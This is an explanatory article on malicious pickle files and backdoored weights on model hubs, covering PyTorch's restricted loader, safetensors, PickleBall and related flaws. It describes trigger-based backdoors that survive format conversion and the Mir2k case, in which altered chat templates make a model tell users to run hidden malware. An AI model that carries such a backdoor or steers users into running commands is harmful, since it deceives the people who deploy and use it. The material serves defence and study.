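# Malicious and backdoored pretrained models on model hubs and registries

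## What model hubs and registries do

A model hub is a public website where anyone can upload a trained machine-learning model and anyone else can download it. The largest is Hugging Face, owned by an American company of the same name. A model registry does a similar job inside one organisation. It stores versions of the models that the organisation has made or brought in from outside, and staff approve which ones can be used. Together, hubs and registries determine which model files reach the people who run models or build on them. A malicious file can cause harm in two ways. It can run an attacker's program on the computer that opens it, or it can open safely but contain a model that works well until it meets a circumstance its maker chose in advance, and then misbehaves.

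A trained model consists of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A small text classifier has millions of weights, and the largest language models have more than a trillion. Training adjusts the weights gradually until the outputs are good enough. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint. A person can learn almost nothing about how a model will behave just by looking at its weights.

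Serialization saves a model in memory, including its weights, to a file, and deserialization rebuilds the model from that file, usually on somebody else's machine. Pickle, Python's general serialization format, holds instructions that can call functions, so loading a pickle file can run code. The safetensors format holds only the weights' raw numbers and a description of the arrays they form. GGUF, popular for running language models on one's own computer, packs weights and metadata into a single file.

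Each model on a hub has a repository. Hugging Face defines its repositories as version-controlled folders, so every change leaves a record and earlier versions remain available. A model's repository holds the weights and a configuration file, often a chat template (a small script that assembles the text the model reads), and sometimes other code. It can also hold a model card, a page where the author describes the model's intended uses and limitations.

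### Scale and ownership

Hugging Face had 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026, according to a scan of all of them reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026). The company had about 250 employees in 2025, or one for roughly every 13,000 model repositories, so its staff can't check every upload by hand.

In late August 2026, Fortune (2026) and others reported that the chipmaker NVIDIA would buy Hugging Face. NVIDIA confirmed on 3 September that it had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. According to the announcement, more than 18 million people and more than 200,000 companies use Hugging Face. The announcement also includes a promise that the platform will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need NVIDIA hardware to use it. NVIDIA is already the largest contributor of open models to the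 site, with more than 500.

NVIDIA has not completed its purchase of Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, relays that the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let NVIDIA "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". On 4 December, the purchase still needed regulatory clearance and the companies expected to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

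Other hubs include Alibaba's ModelScope, Google's Kaggle, and Civitai, which specialises in image-generation models. Common registry products are MLflow and the registries inside Amazon SageMaker and Azure Machine Learning. Hubs and registries overlap, since Hugging Face also offers companies private space for their teams.

### Why people download checkpoints

Training a capable model from scratch takes a lot of data, many specialised chips and people who know how to use both. Fine-tuning takes far less because it starts from a checkpoint that someone else has trained and trains it further for a particular purpose. For example, a model can be fine-tuned to sort customer complaints by department, using a few thousand that staff have already sorted. The pretrained model has already learned most of what it needs about language, so it only has to learn how to sort the complaints. NVIDIA likewise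 says open models are valuable because startups, universities and public institutions can build on them "without training every model from scratch". Many users run the checkpoint without any further training. Running it on their own machines also keeps their data there.

Users who download a pretrained model instead of training their own rely on training they did not see, which can be the work of several people. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million Hugging Face models and drew up family trees linking each fine-tuned model to the one it started from. Some lineages have many descendants. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face went to models that had gone through at least two rounds of such changes. Anyone who downloads one of these models depends on the maker of the original and on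 everyone who altered it afterwards.

### The path of one checkpoint

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traces the public uses of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database lists as flagged. A model is flagged when a scanner (a tool that inspects a model file without loading it) marks it as risky, whether or not it is malicious. The example the paper follows most closely is lxyuan/distilbert-student, a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads that labels text by the attitude it expresses.

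A model's developer decides when it is good enough to publish, which format to save it in and what to write on the model card. The developer also knows more about the model than anyone who handles it later, including which data it was trained on, which earlier checkpoint it started from, if any, and whether anyone deliberately added something to it. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, uploading a model takes only logging in, creating a repository and pushing the files to it. Developers can sign their uploads with a cryptographic key, but Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that a signature guarantees where a file came from, not that it is safe.

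A hub's operator decides whether a repository stays up, how prominently it appears and what warnings it carries. The operator can base these decisions on the files and whatever the uploader chose to write about them. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, each new commit, or saved change, triggers a scan, so files are inspected after they are uploaded. The scan can take a few minutes, and a file that shows no result may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. When a scan marks a file as unsafe, the site warns users and advises the owner to remove the file.

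Users can also report a repository to the operator. On Hugging Face, a report opens a public discussion, according to the company's *Moderation*. Its content policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks the rules of online platforms, allows staff to then ask the uploader for changes, remove the model from the rankings, disable access to it or suspend the account.

The fine-tuner then picks a checkpoint. Before downloading it, they can read the model card, check the download count and, as the Australian eSafety Commissioner's *Hugging Face* notes, look at scan results. Unless the developer has published the training data, they have to rely on the card to learn how the model was trained. They also choose, often without noticing, whether to load a fixed version or whatever version is in the repository that day. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* shows how to specify an exact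 version by its commit identifier.

Nguyen and colleagues found 24 models fine-tuned from lxyuan/distilbert-student, with 11,925 downloads in total. Only four had switched to safetensors. The other 20 kept the parent model's older format, and most had no scan result of their own. Someone who downloads one of them may therefore see no warning, even though the parent model has one.

A company that wants to use a model may first bring it into its own registry, where a security or platform team usually decides what gets in. This step leaves no public trace, so a count of public uses misses it. Cloudsmith, which sells registries, describes a rule such a team might write in *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks*. The rule refuses any Hugging Face model if the hub's scan is unfinished or its result is anything other than "SAFE". A team that uses this rule in effect adopts the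 hub's judgement. It knows the model's name, its version and the hub's verdict, and perhaps how well the model did in the company's own tests.

Some companies run a second scanner and must reconcile its results with those of the first. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, the documentation for one such product, acknowledges that the hub can label a model dangerous when JFrog's scanner does not flag it as malicious, and vice versa.

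Last, a programmer puts the model into a product, often with a line of code that names the model and has a software library download and load it. The programmer typically knows that the model works and, if there is a registry, that somebody approved it. Nguyen and colleagues found the name lxyuan/distilbert-student at 594 places in 449 public code repositories. One of these belongs to activepieces, an open-source automation tool, which uses the model in its Hugging Face plugin and publishes container images (ready-to-run packages of software) from that code. Another 82 uses are in Spaces, small web applications that Hugging Face hosts. Someone who types a sentence into one of these applications makes no decision about the model and would have little reason to look up its scan results.

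At each step, the person deciding tends to know less about where the weights came from, while more people depend on the decision. A hub's decisions to publish a model, attach a warning to it or disable it determine what reaches everyone downstream. The hub relies on scan results and user reports to guide these decisions, but much of that information arrives after people have begun to download the model.

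### Malicious files, backdoored weights and risky formats

The database flags lxyuan/distilbert-student because loading its pickle file could run arbitrary code. The flag alone does not show whether anyone put malicious code in the file. News reports and scanner statistics often group together malicious model files, backdoored weights and harmless models in risky formats. This matters because a defence against one may do nothing about another.

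A malicious model file is a file or repository made to run an attacker's program on a user's machine, or to persuade the user or an AI agent to run it. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes goober2, a model on Hugging Face that exploited pickle to open a connection from the victim's machine to a remote one. JFrog flagged it among about 100 worrying models, but cautioned that other security researchers may have uploaded some of them. A pickle file like this does its harm when it is loaded, before the model processes any input and regardless of the quality of the weights. A file that relies on persuasion does no harm until the user or agent runs the program. In a campaign that Düzgün calls Mir2k, the uploader hid a Windows program at the end of two GGUF files and later rewrote their chat templates so that the model's output would tell the user to run the command that unpacks it.

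Backdoored weights, also called trojaned weights, are weights that someone has trained or edited so that the model misbehaves when a particular input or circumstance, called the trigger, occurs and behaves normally otherwise. For example, someone could train a sentiment classifier to label reviews correctly, except that it calls any review favourable if it contains a certain made-up brand name. The file contains no program for a scanner to find, and saving the weights in a safer format preserves the backdoor with everything else the model has learned. The harm occurs only when the trigger appears, perhaps months after the download. A company that tests the classifier on ordinary reviews will probably see nothing wrong.

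The word "backdoor" can also refer to a hidden change to a model's architecture, the sequence of operations it carries out on an input. The database that Nguyen and colleagues drew on has a category of backdoor threats for such changes. These changes are part of the model's written structure, so a tool can at least look for suspicious operations, whereas a backdoor in the weights consists of numbers among millions of others.

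A harmless model can come in a risky format. This commonly happens when a researcher saves a classifier as a pickle file because the software does so by default. Loading that file does no damage, but the format also allows files that do. If an attacker took over the researcher's account and replaced the file with a malicious pickle, users whose software accepts pickle files without restriction would run it just as readily. Harm occurs only if someone exploits the format, which may never happen.

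Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, which introduces JFrog's scanning on the site, notes that code inside a model file "is not always malicious". The flagged model that public code mentions most in the data of Nguyen and colleagues is a tiny test model from Hugging Face, which programmers use mainly in automated software checks. The same paper notes that a model with an unsafe file poses little practical risk if nobody loads it. The number of flagged models therefore doesn't measure the number of attacks or victims. It doesn't measure the number of models with backdoored weights either, because scanners of this kind look for code and unsafe operations.

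### What different kinds of evidence can answer

How much this should worry a user depends on several questions that need different kinds of evidence. Analysis of a file format can show what a file is able to do when a program loads it, but not how often anyone abuses that ability. Reported cases show whether people have uploaded malicious models and how those models worked, but they include only what somebody noticed. Measuring frequency requires surveys of how many models on hubs use risky formats or have been flagged, and of how other people's software loads models.

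Tests of scanners measure how many malicious files a tool misses and what share of harmless models it marks as risky. Security auditors examine hubs, registries and the software around them for ways to substitute one model for another before it reaches the user. Laboratory experiments test whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning, using backdoors the researchers planted themselves and so know are there. Mathematical results address whether any method of searching the weights could be sure of finding every backdoor, which no experiment can settle. A hazard analysis works out how the decision to release a model could lead to harm, even when nobody can yet say how likely the harm is.

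## File formats that run code when a model is loaded

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides model formats into two groups. A data-based format, such as safetensors or GGUF, restricts a file to a fixed layout of numbers and descriptions. A code-based format, such as pickle, also allows instructions that the computer runs while loading the file.

Code-based formats are popular because they are flexible. A programmer can save almost any Python object with pickle and load an equivalent object later without designing a file layout. However, whoever writes the file can also choose what code runs on the computer that loads it.

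### The pickle machine

Python's developers describe a pickle, in comments on the source code, as "a program for a virtual pickle machine". The machine is software that comes with Python. It carries out each instruction in the file once, in order, until it reaches one named STOP. It keeps objects in a stack and a memo. Most instructions put an object on top of the stack or take objects off. The memo is a numbered store for objects that the machine will need again, such as an array shared by two parts of a model. At STOP, the object on top of the stack becomes the result of loading.

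By itself, the pickle machine can do very little, because it has no instructions for repeating a step, choosing between two steps or doing arithmetic. Many pickles are also simple. Hugging Face shows one that stores a single sentence in five instructions, and loading it only returns that sentence.

Real models need more than this. Qin and colleagues sort the instructions that matter for security into three kinds: import, invocation and alteration.

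An import instruction fetches a function or class by its name and the name of its module, which is usually a file of Python code. According to Python's official documentation, *pickle*, loading by default imports any function or class named in the data. The pickle contains only the name, so the code must already be on the machine. An attacker can still do harm, because Python comes with functions that delete files, start other programs or run any text as Python code. Importing can also be dangerous even if the imported function or class is never called. The security company Trail of Bits points out in *Never a dill moment* (2021) that Python runs a module's code when it first imports the module.

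A pickle file can contain an instruction that takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back. The function is ordinary Python and can do whatever the user's account has permission to do. Pickle has no instructions for loops or arithmetic, but this offers no protection because the file can call a function that uses them.

An alteration instruction changes an existing object, such as by adding an item to a list. Legitimate checkpoints use these instructions constantly, but they are dangerous when the object is not part of the model. Qin and colleagues show that a file can import an object that Python itself relies on and change it, which affects what later instructions do. Some instructions fit more than one of these categories. For example, BUILD restores an object's saved state, and it calls a method to do so if the object's class defines one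 for that purpose.

### A harmless example, step by step

Python's print function displays text on the screen. The six instructions below import print, give it the word "hello", call it and stop. The right-hand column lists the stack from bottom to top.

| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL builtins print | Imports the print function and puts it on the stack | print |
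| MARK | Puts down a marker to show where the arguments begin | print, marker |
| UNICODE hello | Puts the word on the stack | print, marker, "hello" |
| TUPLE | Gathers everything above the marker into one group of arguments and removes the marker | print, ("hello",) |
| REDUCE | Takes off the function and its arguments, calls the function and puts the result on the stack | None |
| STOP | Takes off the top object and returns it as the result of loading | empty |

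The word appears on the screen at REDUCE, before loading has finished. The print function returns no value, so loading produces None, Python's object for "nothing". A program that expected a model would probably fail, but print has already run. For the same reason, checking the object after loading can't protect a program.

A pickle file can run added code and still load normally. Hugging Face demonstrates this with a pickle containing some text, to which it adds a call that displays a message. Loading the altered file displays the message and then returns the original text. A checkpoint can likewise run an attacker's program and then return a working model, so trying out the model would give the user no reason for suspicion.

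Python's documentation contains a hand-written stream that follows the same six steps but imports a function that passes commands to the operating system. The command in this example only displays a greeting. The machine handles the stream exactly as it handles the one in the table, and would do so even if the command were destructive.

Anyone can examine a pickle without running it. Python's pickletools module lists the instructions in a pickle file, and Hugging Face uses it to show which functions and classes each uploaded pickle imports.

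### Inside a PyTorch checkpoint

PyTorch, the main library for developing models, uses pickle by default to save them. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026), checkpoints since version 1.6 have been ZIP archives that contain a pickle named data.pkl, a folder named data and small files that record technical details such as the format version. The folder holds the raw numbers, with a separate file for each block of memory that the model's arrays occupied. The pickle holds the rest, including each array's name and shape.

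PyTorch's documentation gives an example of a tiny model with two layers. The first layer turns four numbers into two, using eight weights and two added constants, and the second turns those two into one, using two weights and one constant. When PyTorch saves the model, it puts these 13 weights and constants, stored as four arrays, in the data folder. The pickle holds a dictionary, called a state dict, that pairs each array's name, such as "l0.weight", with a description of the array.

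To load the model, PyTorch opens the archive and runs data.pkl on the pickle machine. For each array, the instructions import a PyTorch function that rebuilds arrays, point to the right block of numbers, give the shape and call the function. Another instruction then adds the array to the dictionary under its name. Loading a checkpoint therefore involves importing and calling functions, even if the checkpoint contains only weights.

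Almost all of a large model file is raw numbers, which can't run code. The danger is in the comparatively small pickle, which users rarely see because the archive looks like a single file, usually with a name ending in .pt, .pth or .bin. These extensions don't reliably show what a file contains. Qin and colleagues found 1,266 files on Hugging Face that had extensions suggesting pickle but no valid scan result, and 580 of them turned out not to need pickle.

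A programmer can also save the whole model object instead of its state dict. The pickle then names the class that defines the model, and often other classes it uses, all of which must be available on the machine that loads the file. PyTorch advises against this for compatibility reasons. Loading such a file also involves more imports.

Trail of Bits tested this danger by adding code to a model based on PyTorch's official tutorial. Loading the altered model listed the files in the current folder and sent them to a remote server. The test shows that a checkpoint can steal files, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

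Trail of Bits also points out that code in a pickle could change the model during loading, depending on the time of day or the name of the machine. A company could then test a model that behaves normally on one machine and deploy a misbehaving one on another, even though both machines loaded the same file.

### Why honest models call functions

Copying an object's contents into a file isn't always enough to recreate it elsewhere, because objects often depend on things that exist only while the program is running, such as a particular area of memory. A Python class can therefore define a method named `__reduce__`, which returns a function and the arguments to call it with. Pickle writes the function's name and the arguments into the file, and loading the file calls the function to make a new object.

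*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a small invented library to illustrate how loading a model can run code. The library's array class specifies a function that reads weights from a file, so loading a model made with the library runs that function by design. Storing the function's name instead of its code lets developers fix a bug in a class and still load objects saved with the earlier version, according to Python's documentation.

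Kellas and colleagues examined models from 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 repositories (15.4%), at least one model used a function or class that is not on PyTorch's default list of approved ones. The researchers counted 36 such functions and classes, many from major libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers.

One of these models is flair/ner-english-fast, which finds the names of people, places and organisations in English text and has more than a million downloads. Hugging Face's scanner flags some of its imports as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues checked the model's operations by hand against the source code of the flair library and concluded that the model was harmless. They note that it would take a lot of work for every user to do this for every model.

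A list of forbidden functions would not reliably separate malicious files from harmless ones, because both can use the same function. For example, getattr, which fetches part of an object by name, often appears on such lists. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, count it among the unsafe functions that their detection tool looks for, and an attacker could use it to get hold of something dangerous. But Qin and colleagues report that some YOLO models, which locate objects in images, use getattr to rebuild the component that does the detecting. Forbidding getattr would therefore block those models, while allowing it would let through files that misuse it.

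A list of banned functions would also never be complete. A pickle can name any function in any package on the user's machine, and the person who writes the list can't know what every user has installed. Qin and colleagues conclude that a scanner can't tell from a function's name whether a call is malicious, and has to consider how the file uses the function. The same function can open a configuration file in one model and a file of passwords in another. A restricted loader instead permits only approved functions, but it also refuses some harmless models.

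### Other formats that carry code

Zhao and colleagues compared 15 formats and found that those closest to pickle were the most exposed. Scikit-learn users, who work with decision trees and other fairly small models, often save their models with joblib. Dill and cloudpickle extend pickle to objects that it can't save by itself. Files in all three formats can run arbitrary Python code during loading, by design and for the same reasons as pickle files.

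NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays, saves single arrays as NPY files and collections of arrays as NPZ files. Arrays of numbers in either format are safe from code injection, and Zhao and colleagues rate both formats as safe. But a NumPy array can also hold arbitrary Python objects, which NumPy saves with pickle, so loading these files can also call functions by design. NumPy has a restricted loading mode that refuses such files, and Qin and colleagues used it to find which NumPy files on Hugging Face needed pickle.

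Keras, a library for building neural networks, lets developers add their own Python function to a model as a "Lambda layer". When Keras saves the model in the older HDF5 format, it stores the function's compiled code in the file, whereas a pickle refers to functions by name. Keras does this by design, since the model has to run the function to produce its output. TensorFlow's SavedModel format allows custom operators, which are operations that developers write themselves. Zhao and colleagues consider these less dangerous because the user has to load them explicitly.

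Researchers disagree about some formats. Zhao and colleagues list ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, as not vulnerable to code injection. Kellas and colleagues write that attackers could abuse some operations in ONNX and SavedModel in particular settings, though they know of no real attacks. Zhao and colleagues also list GGUF as not vulnerable, but that rating covers only what a file can run by itself. The Mir2k campaign used GGUF files and relied on persuading the user to run a command.

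Several formats are archives with pickles inside. TorchScript, a PyTorch format for running models outside Python, is a ZIP archive of readable code files, pickles and raw numbers. PyTorch's developers say they modelled the format on Python's own way of organising code, so it carries code by design. NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit puts a pickle-based checkpoint in a TAR archive. The documentation for Fickling, a pickle analysis tool from Trail of Bits, lists several generations of PyTorch archives. Most contain one or more pickles, and one also includes Python code. A scanner that reads only the outer file would miss the pickles and code inside.

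A format offered as pickle-free may still contain pickles. MLflow, the registry software, offers PyTorch's .pt2 format as a pickle-free option, but MLflow's *Pickle-Free Model format* says that PyTorch loads parts of a .pt2 file as pickles without restriction. If a user has forbidden models to run code, MLflow checks that every part would pass PyTorch's restricted loader before it loads the file.

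Formats other than pickle can also run code when a model is loaded. One of MLflow's alternatives saves a model as a Python file, and loading the model runs that file. Other MLflow models come with a folder of code or name the Python module that will load them. One setting blocks all of these, but MLflow allows them by default so that older models continue to work. Most of these checks don't apply on the hosted platform of Databricks, the company that created MLflow. MLflow's stated reason is that the platform protects stored models from unauthorised changes, but that doesn't help if a model was already malicious when an employee put it there.

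In all these cases, the code runs by design. Loaders can also have bugs. A loader meant to refuse code may run it anyway, or a malformed file may make it write to the wrong part of memory. MLflow requires a recent version of PyTorch for its .pt2 check because older versions of the restricted loader have known vulnerabilities. Zhao and colleagues warn that careless handling of NumPy's files could cause similar memory errors. Developers can fix a bug with an update, but they can't remove function calls from pickle without breaking legitimate files that depend on them.

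### Python's warning and the choice of pickle

Python's developers knew pickle could be dangerous long before anyone used it to share neural networks. *3.14.6 Security*, a section of the Python 2.2 manual, advised against loading pickles from untrusted sources. That version also had a safety check that blocked calls to functions not marked as safe for loading.

Python dropped the check in 2003. That January, Python's creator, Guido van Rossum (2003), told other developers in *new features for 2.3?* that loading pickles from an untrusted source was "insane". He had not written pickle with safety in mind, and it might have weaknesses that only a redesign could remove. Later that month, van Rossum and Peters (2003) replaced the check with a warning in *PEP 307*, a formal proposal for changes to Python. They argued that the check gave "a false sense of security", since nobody had done the extensive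 audit needed to show that it worked, and known bugs made it easy to get around. They thought users were better off knowing that pickle was insecure than trusting an unverified protection. Python's documentation still carries a warning: "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust."

Machine-learning developers adopted pickle anyway, mostly because it was convenient. PyTorch's Lua-based predecessor, Torch, had a serialization format written from scratch. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Is new serialization format documented?* explains that PyTorch relies on pickle because it is robust and follows Python's conventions, although this gives the developers less control. Trail of Bits adds that pickle comes with Python, handles custom objects and makes it easy to pause and resume training.

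These advantages matter most to researchers who save and reload their own work. The warning hardly applies to that use, but it applies fully when they download checkpoints from strangers. According to *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, the problem was widely known among security specialists but not in the broader machine-learning community.

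Trail of Bits raised the matter with PyTorch's maintainers in January 2021 and recommended a safer format. Two days later, the maintainers replied that they would consider adding warnings, but that users were responsible for making sure they could trust other people's models. Trail of Bits thought this was insufficient, partly because an attacker could add malicious code to a legitimate model whose published source code looked harmless.

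PyTorch still saves checkpoints with pickle, but since version 2.6, released in January 2025, it has used a restricted loader by default. Qin and colleagues found that 9.3% of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 still used pickle, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

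## Safer formats and restricted loaders

Developers can keep code out of the weights file by using a format without instructions, such as safetensors. They can also load pickle files with a restricted loader, which lets a file use only approved functions. Restricted loaders are harder to implement correctly, but they matter because many older checkpoints exist only as pickles.

### Safetensors byte by byte

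Hugging Face created the safetensors library mainly to remove the need for pickle in PyTorch, according to the library's documentation, *Crate safetensors*. A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of the header. The header follows in JSON and lists each array's name, number type, shape, and the positions where its data begins and ends. The rest of the file is raw numbers.

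Suppose a model has a single array of weights, with two rows and three columns, stored as 32-bit numbers. Each number takes four bytes, so the six numbers take 24. The header could be:

`{"weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}`

This is 62 characters long. The format allows spaces at the end of the header, and in this example 18 spaces bring it to 80 bytes. The whole file then takes 8 + 80 + 24 = 112 bytes.

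| Bytes | Contents | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | The number 80, which is the header's length | 8 |
| 9–88 | The header, including the spaces | 80 |
| 89–112 | The six weights | 24 |

The header gives positions relative to the start of the raw numbers, so position 0 is byte 89 of the file. To load the array, the library reads the header, finds the 24 bytes and treats them as six numbers in two rows of three. The header can't make the library import or call a function. It can include notes, such as the training date, but only as text.

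Safetensors is less flexible than pickle. A safetensors file can't hold custom Python objects or the code for a new architecture, so the user's software has to supply the architecture. But safetensors files often load faster, which gives developers a reason to switch even if they aren't worried about security. A machine can use the header to find the arrays it needs and read only those. Hugging Face reports that this cut the time to load BLOOM, a large language model, onto eight graphics processors from ten minutes to 45 seconds.

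Before it returns any weights, the library checks that each array starts where the previous one ended and that its length matches its type and shape. In the example, a 2 × 3 array of four-byte numbers should take 24 bytes, and it does. The library's source code on docs.rs shows that it also adds up the end position of the last array, the eight opening bytes and the header's length, and rejects the file unless the total equals the file's actual length. The example passes because 24 + 8 + 80 = 112. If someone added one byte to the end, the file would be 113 bytes long and the library would refuse to load it.

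This check prevents someone from attaching a second file to the model. Without it, a single file could be valid in two formats, and two programs could load different models from it. A company might inspect the safetensors model while its product ran the other one.

Hugging Face also limits the header to 100 MB so that an enormous header can't tie up a machine. Arrays can't overlap, because a small file could otherwise describe many large arrays that all used the same bytes, and loading them could fill the machine's memory.

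### The 2023 audit and the move to the PyTorch Foundation

The safetensors library did not always reject extra bytes. Trail of Bits found the problem in a March 2023 audit arranged by Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the AI company Stability AI. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) report in *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* that the library checked for gaps between arrays but not for data after the last one. An attacker could append a Keras model to a safetensors file and produce a file valid in both formats. The auditors demonstrated the problem by making their PDF report double as a ZIP archive containing four such files.

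The audit took two consultants one week and produced ten findings. Three were of medium severity, three were low and three were informational. The auditors could not determine the severity of the other one.

A low-severity finding concerned headers that list the same array name twice. Some JSON readers keep the first entry and others keep the last, so different programs could load different weights from the same file. Hugging Face's library already rejected such headers. The format's documentation now forbids them, but warns that other software may not enforce the rule.

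The finding of undetermined severity was in a script that converts PyTorch checkpoints to safetensors. The script loaded the original pickle without restrictions, so a malicious checkpoint could run code on the machine doing the conversion, even though the resulting safetensors file would be safe to load. The auditors didn't know whether Hugging Face ran this script on its hub or what protections the script had there.

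EleutherAI said the audit showed that safetensors was safe and ready to become the default. It stressed that the auditors had found no critical flaw that let a file run code, and said that developers had fixed the problem with files valid in two formats. The audit report is less positive, rating the library's memory safety as strong but its arithmetic and handling of untrusted data as weak. These ratings apply to the version from March 2023, before the fixes, and a one-week review can't rule out other flaws. The audit also provides little evidence about other programs that read safetensors files with their own code. Still, the library's small size makes it easier to review. Hugging Face put it at about 400 lines of code, compared with 210,000 for the HDF5 library.

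The auditors also recommended replacing JSON with a simpler binary layout and adding a version number and an identifying mark at the start of each file. According to docs.rs, the format still has a JSON header, and each file begins with the header's length.

On 8 April 2026, safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and code repository and oversees the project's governance. Hugging Face's two core maintainers still lead the daily work. NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face would therefore not make NVIDIA the owner of safetensors.

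Safetensors' move to the PyTorch Foundation did not change the format, and existing files work as before. In Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026), two Hugging Face employees describe the move as a step towards "using a safe serialization format everywhere by default". PyTorch does not yet do this, but the safetensors developers are working with its team so that PyTorch's core may use the format.

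### PyTorch's weights-only mode

PyTorch calls its restricted loader weights-only mode. When the pickle machine reaches an import instruction in this mode, it looks up the name in a fixed table of approved functions and classes and stops if the name isn't there. According to comments in PyTorch's source code, the table mainly contains array types, functions that rebuild arrays and a few simple containers. The mode also limits instructions that alter objects. For example, BUILD can restore the state of only three types of object by default.

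The six-instruction pickle that displays "hello" would fail at its first instruction in this mode because `print` isn't in the table, so `print` would never be called.

A checkpoint that contains only a state dict of ordinary tensors loads normally. In *BC-Breaking Change*, PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki explains that checkpoints containing whole model objects will fail, and that users have to approve extra functions or classes for some others, such as those with NumPy arrays. When loading fails, PyTorch's error message includes instructions for approving the missing function or turning off restricted mode, with a warning to do either only if the user trusts the source. Turning off the mode is quicker, but it allows the file to run any code.

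Weights-only mode was opt-in when it first appeared in PyTorch 1.13. PyTorch began warning users in version 2.4 that it would become the default, and made the change in version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025 (PyTorch, 2025). The developers called this an important security improvement, even though it would break some existing programs.

The default applies only when a programmer hasn't chosen otherwise. Kellas and colleagues found that the flair library turns weights-only mode off because its models need functions that aren't on PyTorch's list. Someone who loads a flair model in the usual way therefore gets no protection from the mode, and may not know it. A PyTorch setting forces weights-only mode on whenever a program calls PyTorch's load function, even if the program's code turns it off. An administrator can use this setting without editing the code, but harmless models that need unlisted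 functions will then fail to load.

Weights-only mode has also had flaws. The researcher Ji'an Zhou found that a checkpoint could run commands on the user's machine even with the mode on, which is supposed to prevent this. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, rates the flaw (CVE-2025-32434) as critical and lists every version before 2.6.0 as affected. The entry appeared on 18 April 2025, 79 days after PyTorch released the fixed version.

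A second flaw affected versions in which the mode was already the default. The CVE Program's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes how a malicious checkpoint could corrupt memory and potentially run code. PyTorch fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-24747, in version 2.10.0. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded no exploitation in its assessment of 30 January 2026.

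PyTorch's developers warn that, even in this mode, a file can still crash a program, exhaust the machine's resources, or corrupt memory. A checkpoint may also load without trouble but contain an array that causes memory errors when another part of the program uses it. In the documentation for *torch.load*, the developers still tell users never to load data from an untrusted source.

### PickleBall's separate list for each library

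PyTorch uses the same default list of allowed functions and classes for models from every library, which is why it refuses harmless flair models. PickleBall, developed by Kellas and colleagues, creates a list for each type of model by analysing the source code of the library that loads it. This assumes that a harmless pickle needs only the functions and classes that help rebuild the model. Functions that an attacker adds usually serve some other purpose.

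The researchers illustrate the analysis with a small invented library. It has a Model class, and each model contains an array of the class Tensor.

1. PickleBall starts with Model and allows files to import it.
2. It looks at the types of the model's parts and finds Tensor.
3. Tensor's `__reduce__` method returns a function that reads weights from a file, so PickleBall allows files to import and call that function.
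4. The function needs only a filename, so there are no more classes to examine.

If a pickle tried to call a function that runs operating-system commands, PickleBall would block it, because rebuilding a Model doesn't require that function.

Python makes this analysis difficult because a program can add attributes to an object at runtime that the library's source code may not mention. For example, a researcher might attach training settings to a finished model. When a file imports something unexpected, PickleBall therefore creates a harmless placeholder and raises an error only if the file or program tries to use it. In the tests, 12 flair models loaded even though they contained training information that the analysis had missed.

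Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall and weights-only mode on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious models and pickle files. Both stopped all 84 attacks, but PickleBall loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8%), while weights-only mode loaded 157 (62.3%).

| Library | Harmless models | Weights-only mode loaded | PickleBall loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
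| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 11 other libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |

The overall percentages depend heavily on which libraries the researchers chose. PickleBall and weights-only mode both loaded every model from 11 of them, but weights-only mode loaded none from four others. PickleBall's advantage comes entirely from those four. Of PickleBall's 51 failures, 44 were YOLO models, many of which failed because the files and the library used different names for the same component. The two MeloTTS models loaded but failed during use, when they tried to open another pickle.

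The result against malicious files is encouraging, but it doesn't show that PickleBall would stop every attack. Existing scanners had already identified 82 of the 84 files, and the researchers built the other two to evade scanners, not PickleBall. PickleBall also permits more functions than most models need. In 12 of the 16 libraries, the models called only two functions while loading, but PickleBall allowed at least 61. An attacker might find a way to do harm by combining permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but leave the question open.

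PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to create a library's list, and developers would need to recreate it only when the library's code changed. Checking a model against the list added a median of 1.75% to its loading time. However, the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them properly.

### Code and configuration beside the weights

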